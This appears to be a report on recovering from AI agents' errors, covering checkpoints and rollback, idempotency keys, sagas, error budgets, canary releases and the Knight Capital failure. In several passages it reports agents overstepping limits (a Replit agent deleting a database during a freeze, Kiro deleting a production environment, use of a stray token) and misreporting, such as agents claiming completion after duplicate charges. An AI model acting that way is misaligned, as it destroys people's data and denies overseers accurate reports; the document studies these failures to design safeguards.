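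According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, its checkpoints include the agent's memory of the project and the contents of the database. But a rollback doesn't restore the database by default, so the older code may run against newer data. If a database column has changed since the checkpoint, the restored code may not work. A rollback removes every later change to the project, whoever made it, but users can roll forward if they haven't made new changes since rolling back.

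### When someone else has written since

Waghmare and Sufi ran controlled experiments on this last problem. In one set, an agent edited a text file and a colleague sometimes edited it afterwards. The researchers tried three ways to remove the agent's edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and a three-way merge. The merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from later ones.

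| Colleague's later edit | Restore whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person | Left for a person |

They found similar problems in Git, where each saved set of changes is called a commit. If a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, a command to undo the latest commit removed the colleague's from the branch and left the agent's in place. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. Even when no colleague had added a commit, undoing one made in the middle of a merge lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

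In one case, an agent created a table in a SQLite database, a colleague added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted the table along with the colleague's row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a test that compared the two states would have passed. A rollback test has to check that later legitimate work survives as well as that the error is gone.

For changes to existing rows, Waghmare and Sufi used a conditional undo, which restores the old value only if the row still holds the value the agent wrote. This worked when a colleague had changed a different row. When the colleague had changed the same row, the undo left the newer value in place.

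Each scenario used only two or four made-up examples, and nobody wrote data while the rollback was running. The experiments therefore show how a rollback can destroy work, but not how often it does.

Merging also doesn't detect whether later work depended on the error. If an agent enters a wrong price and a colleague calculates a discount from it in another paragraph, the merge will remove the price and keep the discount. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, a 2014 MIT dissertation, describes a system designed to undo an attacker's changes and their effects while keeping legitimate work. The system records how actions affect one another, and the same kind of record could help trace the effects of an agent's error. Brown and Patterson's replay is another option when all changes pass through one logged interface, as they do for email.

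### How often to save, and where

Frequent checkpoints take time to save, while infrequent ones lose more work at each rollback. Let c be the time a save takes, T the time between saves and M the average time between errors that need a rollback. If errors come at random moments and someone notices them quickly, each rollback loses T/2 of work on average. The share of time lost to saving and redoing work is then about

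c/T + T/(2M)

The working time lost to saving checkpoints and redoing work after rollbacks is smallest when the interval between saves is T = √(2cM), where c is the time each save takes and M is the average time between rollbacks. If a save takes 6 seconds and the agent needs a rollback about every 500 minutes, the best interval is 10 minutes, and the total loss is about 2%.

That interval suits routine work. Before any action that could destroy data, the harness should save a copy regardless of the schedule and confirm that it exists. If it can't save one, it should block the action, as Waghmare and Sufi's software did in the file experiments.

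Old checkpoints matter too, because some errors take weeks to surface. Brown and Patterson's storage system could hold only 31 snapshots. They took snapshots at intervals ranging from ten minutes to a week and thinned out the older ones, so that up to 20 covered the past day and the rest went back as far as a month.

The harness or the storage system should make the copies, and none of the agent's credentials should be able to delete or overwrite them. That includes credentials the agent could find, such as the token in an unrelated file at PocketOS. An agent might also delete copies in its working directory during routine cleanup. The agent that deleted an experiment to free disk space could just as easily have deleted a folder of checkpoints.

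### Choosing the restore point

The checkpoint just before the first error message was often saved after the mistake. One coding agent described earlier went into the wrong directory at step 2 and saw no error until step 23. Restoring step 22 would have brought back a nearly complete website in the wrong directory.

Yu and colleagues choose the latest checkpoint without the condition that caused the failure. This removes the cause and keeps as much good work as possible. Their system uses a model to narrow the search to a range of steps, then compares summaries of the checkpoints in that range.

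A person or agent can search checkpoints more reliably when a program can test each one for the condition. Suppose a customer table has lost some of its rows and there are 64 checkpoints. The searcher restores the middle checkpoint into a separate copy and counts the rows. If they are all there, the loss came later; otherwise, it came earlier. Repeating this on the remaining checkpoints finds the last good one in about six tests. The method works only if the damage stays visible in every later checkpoint.

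If the fault lies in the task description, no checkpoint will help, because the fault is there from the first step. Someone has to correct the description before the agent starts again. Such faults help explain why returning to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

If the error is weeks old, the last good checkpoint will lack weeks of legitimate work. It may then be better to leave the live system running and restore only the damaged records from the checkpoint. If a full rollback is necessary, the operator should save the current state first, even if it is broken. Brown and Patterson's tool did this before every rewind, so an operator who picked the wrong point could go back to the saved state and try another.

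## Retrying and compensating once an action has left the system

Rolling back an agent's files and context doesn't reverse a payment it has already sent. Suppose an agent renews a customer's subscription by charging $1,200 through a payment company. The company takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent assumes from the timeout that the charge failed and sends it again, so the customer pays $2,400.

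When a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the request never arrived, the charge went through, or the request is still in progress and will go through later. If the request never arrived, the agent should send it again. In the other two cases, sending it again would charge the customer twice.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if requesting it several times has the same effect as requesting it once. Setting a subscription's status to "active" is idempotent, but charging a card isn't. A payment company can make charges safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique string that the sender attaches to the request. The company stores the result of the first request under that key. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored result and doesn't charge the card again. An agent whose request times out can therefore retry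 with the same key without knowing whether the first charge went through.

This protection lasts only until the service drops the key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the company's API may drop a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats a request with that key as new. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. An agent that waits over a weekend for someone's approval could resume with an expired key and charge the customer again.

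Keys are also harder to use with agents. An ordinary program can save a request and resend it exactly, but an agent usually writes it again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, point out that the new version may differ slightly, even with settings meant to make a model's output repeatable. If the agent invents a new key, the payment company treats the request as a new charge. If it keeps the key but changes another detail, Stripe returns an error, which prevents a double charge but gives the agent another failure to interpret. Restoring the agent's context to a point before the charge makes a new key more likely, because the context no longer contains the old one.

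It is safer for the harness to assign one idempotency key to each intended action, such as paying a particular invoice, than to calculate the key from the content of the request. With a calculated key, a retry that changes a single word gets a new key and may repeat the action, while two identical charges that the user wanted count as one. The harness should store the assigned key outside the agent's context and use it to replace any key that the model supplies on a retry.

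### Repeated calls in agent frameworks

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products and found that none ensured a tool call took effect exactly once. They collected at least 45 reports of related problems. In LangGraph, tools ran again when an agent resumed from a checkpoint, and a maintainer said the design made this difficult to fix. CrewAI users reported emails going out twice, and n8n users reported repeated charges after retries. In Claude Code, a tool ran a second time after the user approved it.

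Some of the reports describe other problems, such as an undo in Cursor that also reverted the work of unrelated agents. The number of reports depends on how many people use a product, so it doesn't show which framework is safest or how often calls repeat. But the survey is enough to show that designers can't assume the framework will prevent duplicates.

### Checking before retrying

An agent can also check whether the charge exists before sending it again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested this with nine models on simulated services for payments, email, social media posts, tickets, databases and software deployment. Li instructed the models to perform each action exactly once.

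Six stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked whether an action had gone through before retrying it. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, but in 56% when the original request was still in progress. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It checked the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted again. The first post appeared 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, and the agent reported the task as completed.

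Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within ten minutes when the original request has failed, which means it must resend the request within that time. If the original is instead delayed by an hour, every check during those ten minutes gives the same result as if it had failed, so the agent resends it and the action happens twice. Checking is safe only if the service guarantees a maximum delay and the agent waits that long, plus any time the service takes to update its listings, before it checks.

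Waiting works well if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking raised the share of runs that completed the task without duplicates from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour achieved only 84%, and runs took 50 minutes on average. Software that attached keys automatically achieved 94% in a minute and a half.

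Out-of-date listings cause duplicates too. When a confirmation was lost and the agent checked before acting, 13.4% of runs produced duplicates if the listing was out of date and 0.8% if it was current. Agents did better with no listing than with one that missed delayed requests, because without a listing they usually asked a human operator. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, but a real one might not.

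A safeguard can also make a model less cautious. When GPT-6 Sol was told that the software would check before any retry, the model asked the operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate on delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

Keys prevented most duplicates without making the agent wait. When every service accepted them, models attached a key in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. With delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68% of them caused duplicates. Only two retries used a new key, and both caused duplicates. Omitting the key was a bigger problem in these runs than changing it, but the agents still had their first request in context, and an agent may lose that request after a rollback.

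Users can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate charge. In 90% of the runs with duplicates, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### UndoBench

Many harnesses and software libraries resend failed requests automatically, before the model can decide whether to check. In Li's experiments, automatic resending lowered the share of runs completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) tested fixed recovery rules of this kind in more detail.

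They ran each task twice from the same starting state, once normally and once with an injected fault. An agent that fails both times may be unable to do the task, so they measured recovery only on pairs where the normal run succeeded. To count as a recovery, the run with the fault had to reach the goal without any missing or duplicated effects.

The main study covered 12 tasks, two agent frameworks and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. In every run with a fault, the action went through but the confirmation didn't arrive. The agents succeeded in 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs (83.54%). In the 2,406 matching runs with a fault, they recovered in 1,124 (46.72%).

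| Recovery rule | Recovered, of pairs where the normal run succeeded | Duplicate effects, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry, up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Retry with a local log of calls | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The local log hardly helped because it recorded what the agent had sent but not whether the service had acted on it. Keys helped more on average, but with only 12 tasks, the confidence interval for the improvement is 0 to 24 percentage points. The results for individual tasks are more informative.

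| Task | What the service does with a repeat | Recovered with naive retry | Recovered with keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | Recognises the key | 40% | 100% |
| Wire transfer | Recognises the key | 65% | 100% |
| Sending notifications to several systems | Recognises the key | 100% | 100% |
| Switching cloud traffic; tagging a software release | Repeat is harmless or rejected | 100% | 100% |
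| Changing a database's structure | Rejects the repeat | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Contract renewal; dividend payment; pager alert; file copy; ticket escalation | Ignores the key | 0% | 0% |

Keys didn't prevent duplicates in the last five tasks because the receiving services ignored them. All 400 trials that used keys on those tasks produced duplicates. Keys don't explain the gain on the database task either, because the database itself blocked repeats. The table omits the twelfth task, replacing a stored file, because the models never completed it, even without a fault.

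Sah and colleagues then tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on the same tasks. The models succeeded in 80.69% and 77.71% of normal runs, but with naive retry they recovered in 21.08% and 21.89% of cases. Duplicates occurred in 65.62% and 51.25% of trials. Keys raised recovery to about 33% for both models. More capable models probably didn't help because the retry rule resends a failed call without leaving the decision to the model.

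When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise keys, the two commercial models recovered in 97.24% of cases, with no duplicates in 960 trials. The other 21 cases failed because the model gave an invalid response, in 17 of them before the agent had called any tool. This is strong evidence that the services caused most of the earlier failures.

### When the fault happens

The timing of the fault also matters. Sah and colleagues used four of the tasks to compare faults that occurred before an action had changed anything, partway through it, and after it had finished but before the confirmation arrived. They also added a rule to check the service's state before retrying. The table shows how often the two commercial models recovered.

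| Recovery rule | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Confirmation lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Retry with a key | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Retry with a local log | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

If an action is interrupted before it changes anything, resending it is safe, so the choice of rule makes little difference. An interruption partway through is harder to recover from because the system is in neither its original state nor its finished one. Checking first recovered every run of the cloud deployment task, where the check showed that the new service already existed and the agent only had to direct traffic to it. It recovered no runs of the other tasks. In the Git task, for example, an interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further work, and the rule had no way to remove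 it.

In another test with lost confirmations, checking before resending recovered every run on the 11 tasks that Sah and colleagues could score. But on seven of these tasks, the check couldn't establish whether the action had happened, so the action wasn't resent. That was the right choice only because every action in the test had gone through. If a payment request had never arrived, not resending it would have left the customer uncharged.

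### Sagas

Sometimes an action goes through as intended, but a later step fails and makes it unwanted. If nobody can erase the action, a compensating action, such as a refund, may offset it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way to organise these actions for long-running database work. A saga is a chain of steps T₁ to Tₙ, each of which has a compensating action C. Either every step succeeds, or the system stops after some step j and compensates in reverse order:

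T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. If a step reserved an airline seat, its compensation subtracts one from the current number of reservations, which keeps any bookings that other people have made since.

Suppose an agent books a trip to Berlin and Cologne in this order:

| Step | Price | Loss if cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound flight | $700 | $100 |
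| Berlin hotel | $500 | $0 |
| Train to Cologne | $60 | $60 (non-refundable) |
| Cologne hotel | $300 | $0 |
| Return flight | $700 | $100 |

The first four bookings succeed, but the return flight is full. The saga cancels the Cologne hotel, cannot compensate for the train, and then cancels the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight. The traveller loses $160 and has no trip. If the agent had left the train until last, the loss would have been $100.

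Leaving the non-refundable step until last is a good rule of thumb, but the best order also depends on how likely each booking is to fail. Suppose only the train and the return flight remain, with a 1% chance that the train is full and a 10% chance that the flight is. If the agent books the train first, it loses an average of 0.99 × 0.10 × $60, or $5.94, from having to cancel the train when the flight is full. If it books the flight first, it loses an average of 0.90 × 0.01 × $100, or $0.90. But if the train has a 30% chance of being full and the flight only 1%, the agent should book the train first.

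Some services let the agent hold a booking and confirm it later. Restate, which makes software for running multi-step processes, notes that such holds usually expire on their own. An agent could hold both flights and both hotels before buying the train ticket. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, which completes the missing steps instead of undoing the finished ones. For this trip, a return flight the next day might cost less than cancelling everything.

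### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to groups of agents. It records each completed action, how to compensate for it and which other actions depend on it. If a flight booking fails, the software can use these records to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that depend on it, then replan only that part of the trip. Separate validators check the agents' work. Each has a short context so that it is less likely to lose track of requirements.

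In a March 2025 study, four models attempted two planning problems, each with and without a disruption. In one, a driver called Pat had to collect friends from an airport before a wedding. Pat reached the airport at 12:40, and a traffic alert came at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat leaving for the airport at 1:05, even though Pat was already there. An agent that makes real bookings could make the same error and buy a second ticket, which is a good reason to keep a record of completed actions outside the model.

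The experiments provide much less evidence about compensation. The travel booking system is a worked example of the design, and the tests involved schedules, not real or simulated purchases. Chang and Geng describe SagaLLM's advantages mostly in words and give no success rates. They also write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, although they describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible.

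### When compensation fails

A cancellation is also a request to an outside service, so its confirmation can go missing too. A refund therefore needs its own idempotency key, or a retry might refund the customer twice. In Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, a sample travel agent adds each cancellation to a list before making the booking, so it can still try to cancel a booking whose confirmation never arrives. The cancellation must also be safe to run if the booking doesn't exist.

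Some cancellations fail however often the agent retries them, perhaps because of a bug or because a deadline has passed. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a saga in this position as stuck, since the system can neither finish nor undo it. They suggest either running alternative code that achieves the same result another way or having a person make the repair. If a hotel booking site doesn't respond, for example, the alternative code might cancel through the hotel.

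One stuck cancellation shouldn't hold up the rest. In Restate's sample code, a permanent error in one cancellation would end the loop and leave the earlier bookings in place. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* notes that compensation needn't follow the exact reverse order and that some steps can run in parallel, so the harness can continue with any cancellations that don't depend on the stuck one. It should also immediately give a person the references, amounts and cancellation deadlines for the remaining bookings, because a hotel that is free to cancel today may charge the full price tomorrow.

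## Applying site reliability engineering to agent actions

Refunds and cancellations repair single actions, but an agent that helps run a live service may change it hundreds of times a month, and some of those changes will be wrong however carefully people check them. Companies that run large websites have long had this problem with human engineers. Google addresses it with site reliability engineering, a way of running services in which engineers expect some changes to fail and limit the damage from each failure.

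Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that a service shouldn't aim to be 100% reliable. Each further gain in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the one before, and users may not notice it. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999%. Making a service more reliable also slows down improvements that users would notice.

### Service targets and error budgets

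The people responsible for a service set a target, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Over a 30-day month, this budget allows 43.2 minutes of complete outage. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because its services are rarely down everywhere at once. A service with a 99.99% target that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them.

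Developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing and work on testing and reliability instead. The table shows how much of the budget three failures would use for a service with a 99.9% target if every affected request failed.

| Failure | Equivalent complete outage | Share of a month's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty change sent to 5% of traffic for 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 1.2% |
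| The same change sent to all traffic for 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 23% |
| Outage of 13 hours | 780 minutes | About 18 months' worth |

An agent's changes can count against the same error budget as everyone else's. An agent can also have its own budget, based on how many tasks it gets right. The documentation for *agent-sre*, a software package that tracks such budgets, gives an example with a 95% success target over 24 hours. An agent that does 100 tasks a day could fail five of them and still meet that target, even if one of those failures deleted a production database.

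Google distinguishes failures by severity. In a program for managing contacts, a missing profile picture is an annoyance, while showing one user's private contacts to another may justify shutting down the whole service. An agent's error budget therefore works best for frequent, minor failures. Lost data and leaked secrets need separate limits, because no number of successful tasks makes up for them.

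### Small changes and a small first release

Most incidents at Google begin with a release of new software or settings, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*. Google recommends keeping releases small because they are easier to roll back. If an agent puts twenty changes into one release and one of them breaks the service, a rollback also removes the other nineteen. Agents can write very large changes quickly, so the software that deploys their work should reject any release above a set size.

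Next, engineers send a small share of the traffic to the changed version and compare the results with the rest. This is called a canary release. If the change works, they move more of the traffic to it in stages. In Google's example, a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives, so releasing it to 5% of traffic makes only 1% of all requests fail, instead of 20%.

That 1% can go unnoticed among ordinary errors if engineers monitor only the service as a whole, so they need separate figures for the canary. They should also compare the canary with the old version running at the same time, because comparing Monday's new version with Sunday's old one would also pick up differences between a working day and a weekend.

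A canary needs enough requests to reveal a fault. Suppose a change breaks one request in 1,000 on a service that receives 100 requests a minute. A 5% canary gets 50 requests in ten minutes, which gives it about a 5% chance of hitting the fault. It would have to run for about ten hours to have a 95% chance. Short canaries are good at catching changes that break everything but often miss rare faults.

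An agent that has to correct 10,000 customer records can change 100 first, then wait for a separate program to check them. The harness should choose those 100 at random, since the first 100 in the database may all be old accounts with the same format. A company can also try out a new model or new instructions on 5% of the agent's tasks.

### Automatic rollback and STRATUS

If a canary's error rate rises too far above that of the old version, the deployment software can send all traffic back to the old version without waiting for a person. This works even if the agent doesn't notice its own error, which matters because agents often carry on after making one. Google recommends judging a canary by a few measures that reflect users' experience, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poor choice because it varies for harmless reasons and so causes false alarms, and operators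 who get too many of these may start ignoring the canary or switch it off.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, applied automatic rollback to repairs. Their system is a team of four agents that fixes failures in cloud services. One agent detects the failure, another diagnoses it, a third makes changes, and the fourth undoes them if necessary. A repair works as follows:

1. The software records the state of the system and allows only one agent at a time to change anything.
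2. The repair agent carries out a plan of up to 20 commands.
3. The software calculates how severe the failure is now.
4. If the severity is no higher than before the plan, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try another plan.

The severity score is

w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. The check comes at the end of a plan, so things may get worse in the meantime. In one example, the score rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, and the changes stay. In another, it rises from 15 to 30 and the undo agent restores the earlier state. Users still experience whatever happens in between.

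Undo in STRATUS requires every action to be reversible, so the system blocks some destructive commands and replaces others, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an action affects outside systems or data inside an application.

They tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated cloud failures.

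| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems solved | ITBench, 18 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Several attempts without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine. Failed repairs seem to have left the system in a state that was harder to fix. On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight of its problems, restarting the affected programs removed the fault, because the benchmark's artificial faults didn't survive a restart. Real faults, such as wrong settings, often persist after one. Both benchmarks are small and GPT-4o is an old model, so the comparison between versions is more useful than the success rates.

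The severity score covers only what the monitoring can detect. If a repair accidentally switches off nightly backups, it may trigger no alert, and the backups will stay off. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects can go unnoticed. The score can also hide damage because it adds unlike things. With all three weights set to 1, a repair that clears five alerts and takes down four machines counts as an improvement. Kang and colleagues object that people can examine the rollback only after the actions have run.

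Checking several signals can reveal some failures that a single signal would miss. In one AIOpsLab problem, every program appeared to be running normally, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS also used test requests to decide whether it had finished, so it kept looking and found that one program was running the wrong file.

### Change freezes and an agent's autonomy

Google points out that a halt to releases works only if someone has the authority to enforce it. For an agent, that means taking away its permission to change production. An instruction isn't enough, since the Replit agent deleted a database during a freeze it had only been told to observe. The freeze should still allow rollbacks and repairs that a person has approved. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) says that such a policy isn't meant as a punishment and that halting change is undesirable.

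Permissions can also vary by environment during normal operation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes that an agent may change a development system freely, must notify someone when it changes staging, and needs approval to change production. It may never delete anything in production. Each approval covers one exact call and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else.

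A company could combine these ideas by letting the agent do more when much of the error budget is left. For a service with 43.2 minutes a month, the rules might look like this:

| Budget left | What the agent may do in production |
|---|---|
| More than 21.6 minutes | Release small changes, to 5% of traffic first |
| 4.3 to 21.6 minutes | Release only changes of a kind that has worked before, at most five a day |
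| Less than 4.3 minutes | Propose changes for a person to release |
| None | Roll back its own changes |

If one of the agent's changes takes the service down for 25 minutes, 18.2 minutes of the budget remain, so the agent moves to the second row. The deployment software should read the remaining budget and adjust the agent's credentials. Outages that the agent didn't cause should count too, because any outage leaves users less patient with the next one.

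The error budget works partly as an incentive for human developers. Google finds that they ask for more testing themselves when the budget runs low, because they don't want to delay their next launch. An agent has no launch to protect, so the budget can restrain it only by limiting what it is allowed to do, though the team that runs the agent may still have the incentive.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which an agent's autonomy grows and shrinks with a budget for the quality of its decisions. Its three studies classify reported agent failures, available tools and companies' public deployments. None tests whether the arrangement reduces harm, and there seems to be no published test elsewhere. Evidence on related practices is also limited. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, traces the production evidence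 on reliable agent applications to a single study.

A test would need to look for two likely problems. First, restricting an agent sends more decisions to people, possibly during an outage when they have the least time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a separate budget for this reason. People refuse fewer dangerous commands as requests pile up, so an agent with a low budget should make fewer changes as well as need more approvals. Second, if the budget resets on the first of the month, the restrictions end even if nobody has fixed what went wrong. After a serious incident, a person should have to lift them.

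### The Kiro outage and blameless reviews

After an incident, site reliability engineers hold a blameless review. They assume that people will make errors, look for what allowed the error to do harm, and change the system accordingly. In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services led to a public argument about whether to blame an AI agent or the engineer using it.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported an AWS outage, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to change a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer, who didn't need the second person's approval that Amazon normally requires. Employees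 also described a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool, and one employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event briefly interrupted one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual commands, and said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

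The two accounts could both be partly right, since the role may have allowed too much and the agent may also have made a bad choice that the role allowed. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon is right that anyone with that role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete the environment.

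If Cost Explorer had a 99.9% availability target, its 13-hour outage would have used up 18 months of error budget for customers in the affected region. Averaged over 39 regions with equal traffic, it comes to 20 minutes, less than half of one month's budget. A company that ties an agent's autonomy to the global figure might let the agent carry on as before.

Whatever it thought of the cause, Amazon changed the system by introducing mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder also mentions staff training. A reviewer might have stopped the deletion, but only if they read the request carefully. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by a company that sells code-checking software. In it, 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. A role with narrower permissions would block the deletion even if the reviewer were careless. Amazon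 may have narrowed the role too, since it mentions "numerous safeguards" but names only the peer review.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon had called a meeting about outages in its online shop, some linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than they should have. This last point is the most useful for a blameless review, because the next bad advice may come from a different source.

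An agent's harness can keep every command and result, so reviewers of an error should work from that record and the permissions the agent had at the time, not from the agent's own explanation. As in the PocketOS case, stricter instructions alone would leave the next agent with the same access.

### One-off actions and late signals

Some actions can't be tried on a small scale first. An agent can't test a deletion on 5% of a volume, or wire 5% of a payment to check that it has the right supplier. Designers can sometimes divide a large action, for example by moving a few customers to a new database before the rest. Practising with artificial requests has its own risks, and Google warns that doing this on a billing system might charge real customers. When an action can't be divided, designers have to rely on previews, delays and approvals.

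Service metrics also fail to reveal many of these errors. If an agent deletes last year's invoices, the website's error rate stays the same, so an automatic rollback triggered by that rate would never start. The loss may go unnoticed until an accountant needs the invoices.

An agent's speed causes trouble even when the signals are good. If an agent makes a change every minute and a fault takes 30 minutes to show, about 30 more changes will follow before anyone notices the fault. Some may depend on the faulty change, which makes it harder to remove. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time so that engineers can tell which change caused a problem. With 30-minute canaries, that allows 48 releases a day. An agent that produces 200 changes a day would have to slow down or combine four or five changes in each release, which makes faults harder to trace.

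Late signals matter most when nobody can undo an action. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. The simulation generated orders at random instead of running language models. When a supplier announced a price rise, many agents ordered at once. Every order was within its agent's limit, but the combined loss averaged 2.4 times what the company would accept.

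Halting all the agents once the observed loss reached $250,000 kept the final loss to 1.03 times that limit when losses were visible immediately. When losses took as long to appear as the rush of orders lasted, the final loss was 2.2 times the limit, little better than with no halt. An emergency stop that waits for evidence of harm will likewise act too late if the harm is slow to appear.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose charging a shared budget before each action instead. The software reserves a cautious estimate of what the company couldn't recover, which in the simulation was 52% of an order's value. It reserves $26,000 for a $50,000 order, so nine such orders fit within the budget and the software refuses the tenth. This kept losses within the limit in all 300 runs, but the software also refused 86% of the orders placed during the rush, including any that the company would have wanted.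 The protection depends on the estimates, and losses can still exceed the limit if someone labels a nonrefundable order as refundable or if many orders go bad for the same reason.

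## Stopping errors made at machine speed

In the simulation of purchasing agents, losses appeared too slowly for the emergency stop to help. An emergency stop can also fail when errors happen fast, because the damage may be done before anyone understands the first warning. The best-documented case involved a faulty program, not an AI agent, at Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, the program spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for, and the company lost more than $460 million.

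### How Knight Capital lost control of its orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which penalised Knight, traces the failure to code that the company had stopped using in 2003. The code, a feature called Power Peg, was part of Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Power Peg kept sending these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg would not have stopped when a customer's order was filled, but nobody switched it on for seven years.

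To prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors' orders in 2012, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg. It reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, to switch the new code on. Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one server and no second person checked the work. The staged installation didn't expose the mistake, presumably because orders with the flag arrived only when the NYSE's program started on 1 August. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the finance professor James Angel criticised the NYSE for starting the program all at once instead of with a few test stocks. NYSE officials replied that they had told firms to use the program for only a few stocks at first.

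Knight had some warning. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening 89 minutes later, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. To fill 212 customer orders, the router sent out millions of orders of its own, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. (The SEC's press release gives the number of orders as more than 4 million.) Another part of Knight's software recorded that the 212 orders had been filled, but it didn't send that information to the router.

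Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened, but the router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, perhaps because they suspected the latest change. This made things worse, because the rollback didn't change the incoming orders. They still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too.

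Knight Capital could have stopped the unwanted trading by disconnecting its order router, even before anyone knew the cause. The SEC found that the firm had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

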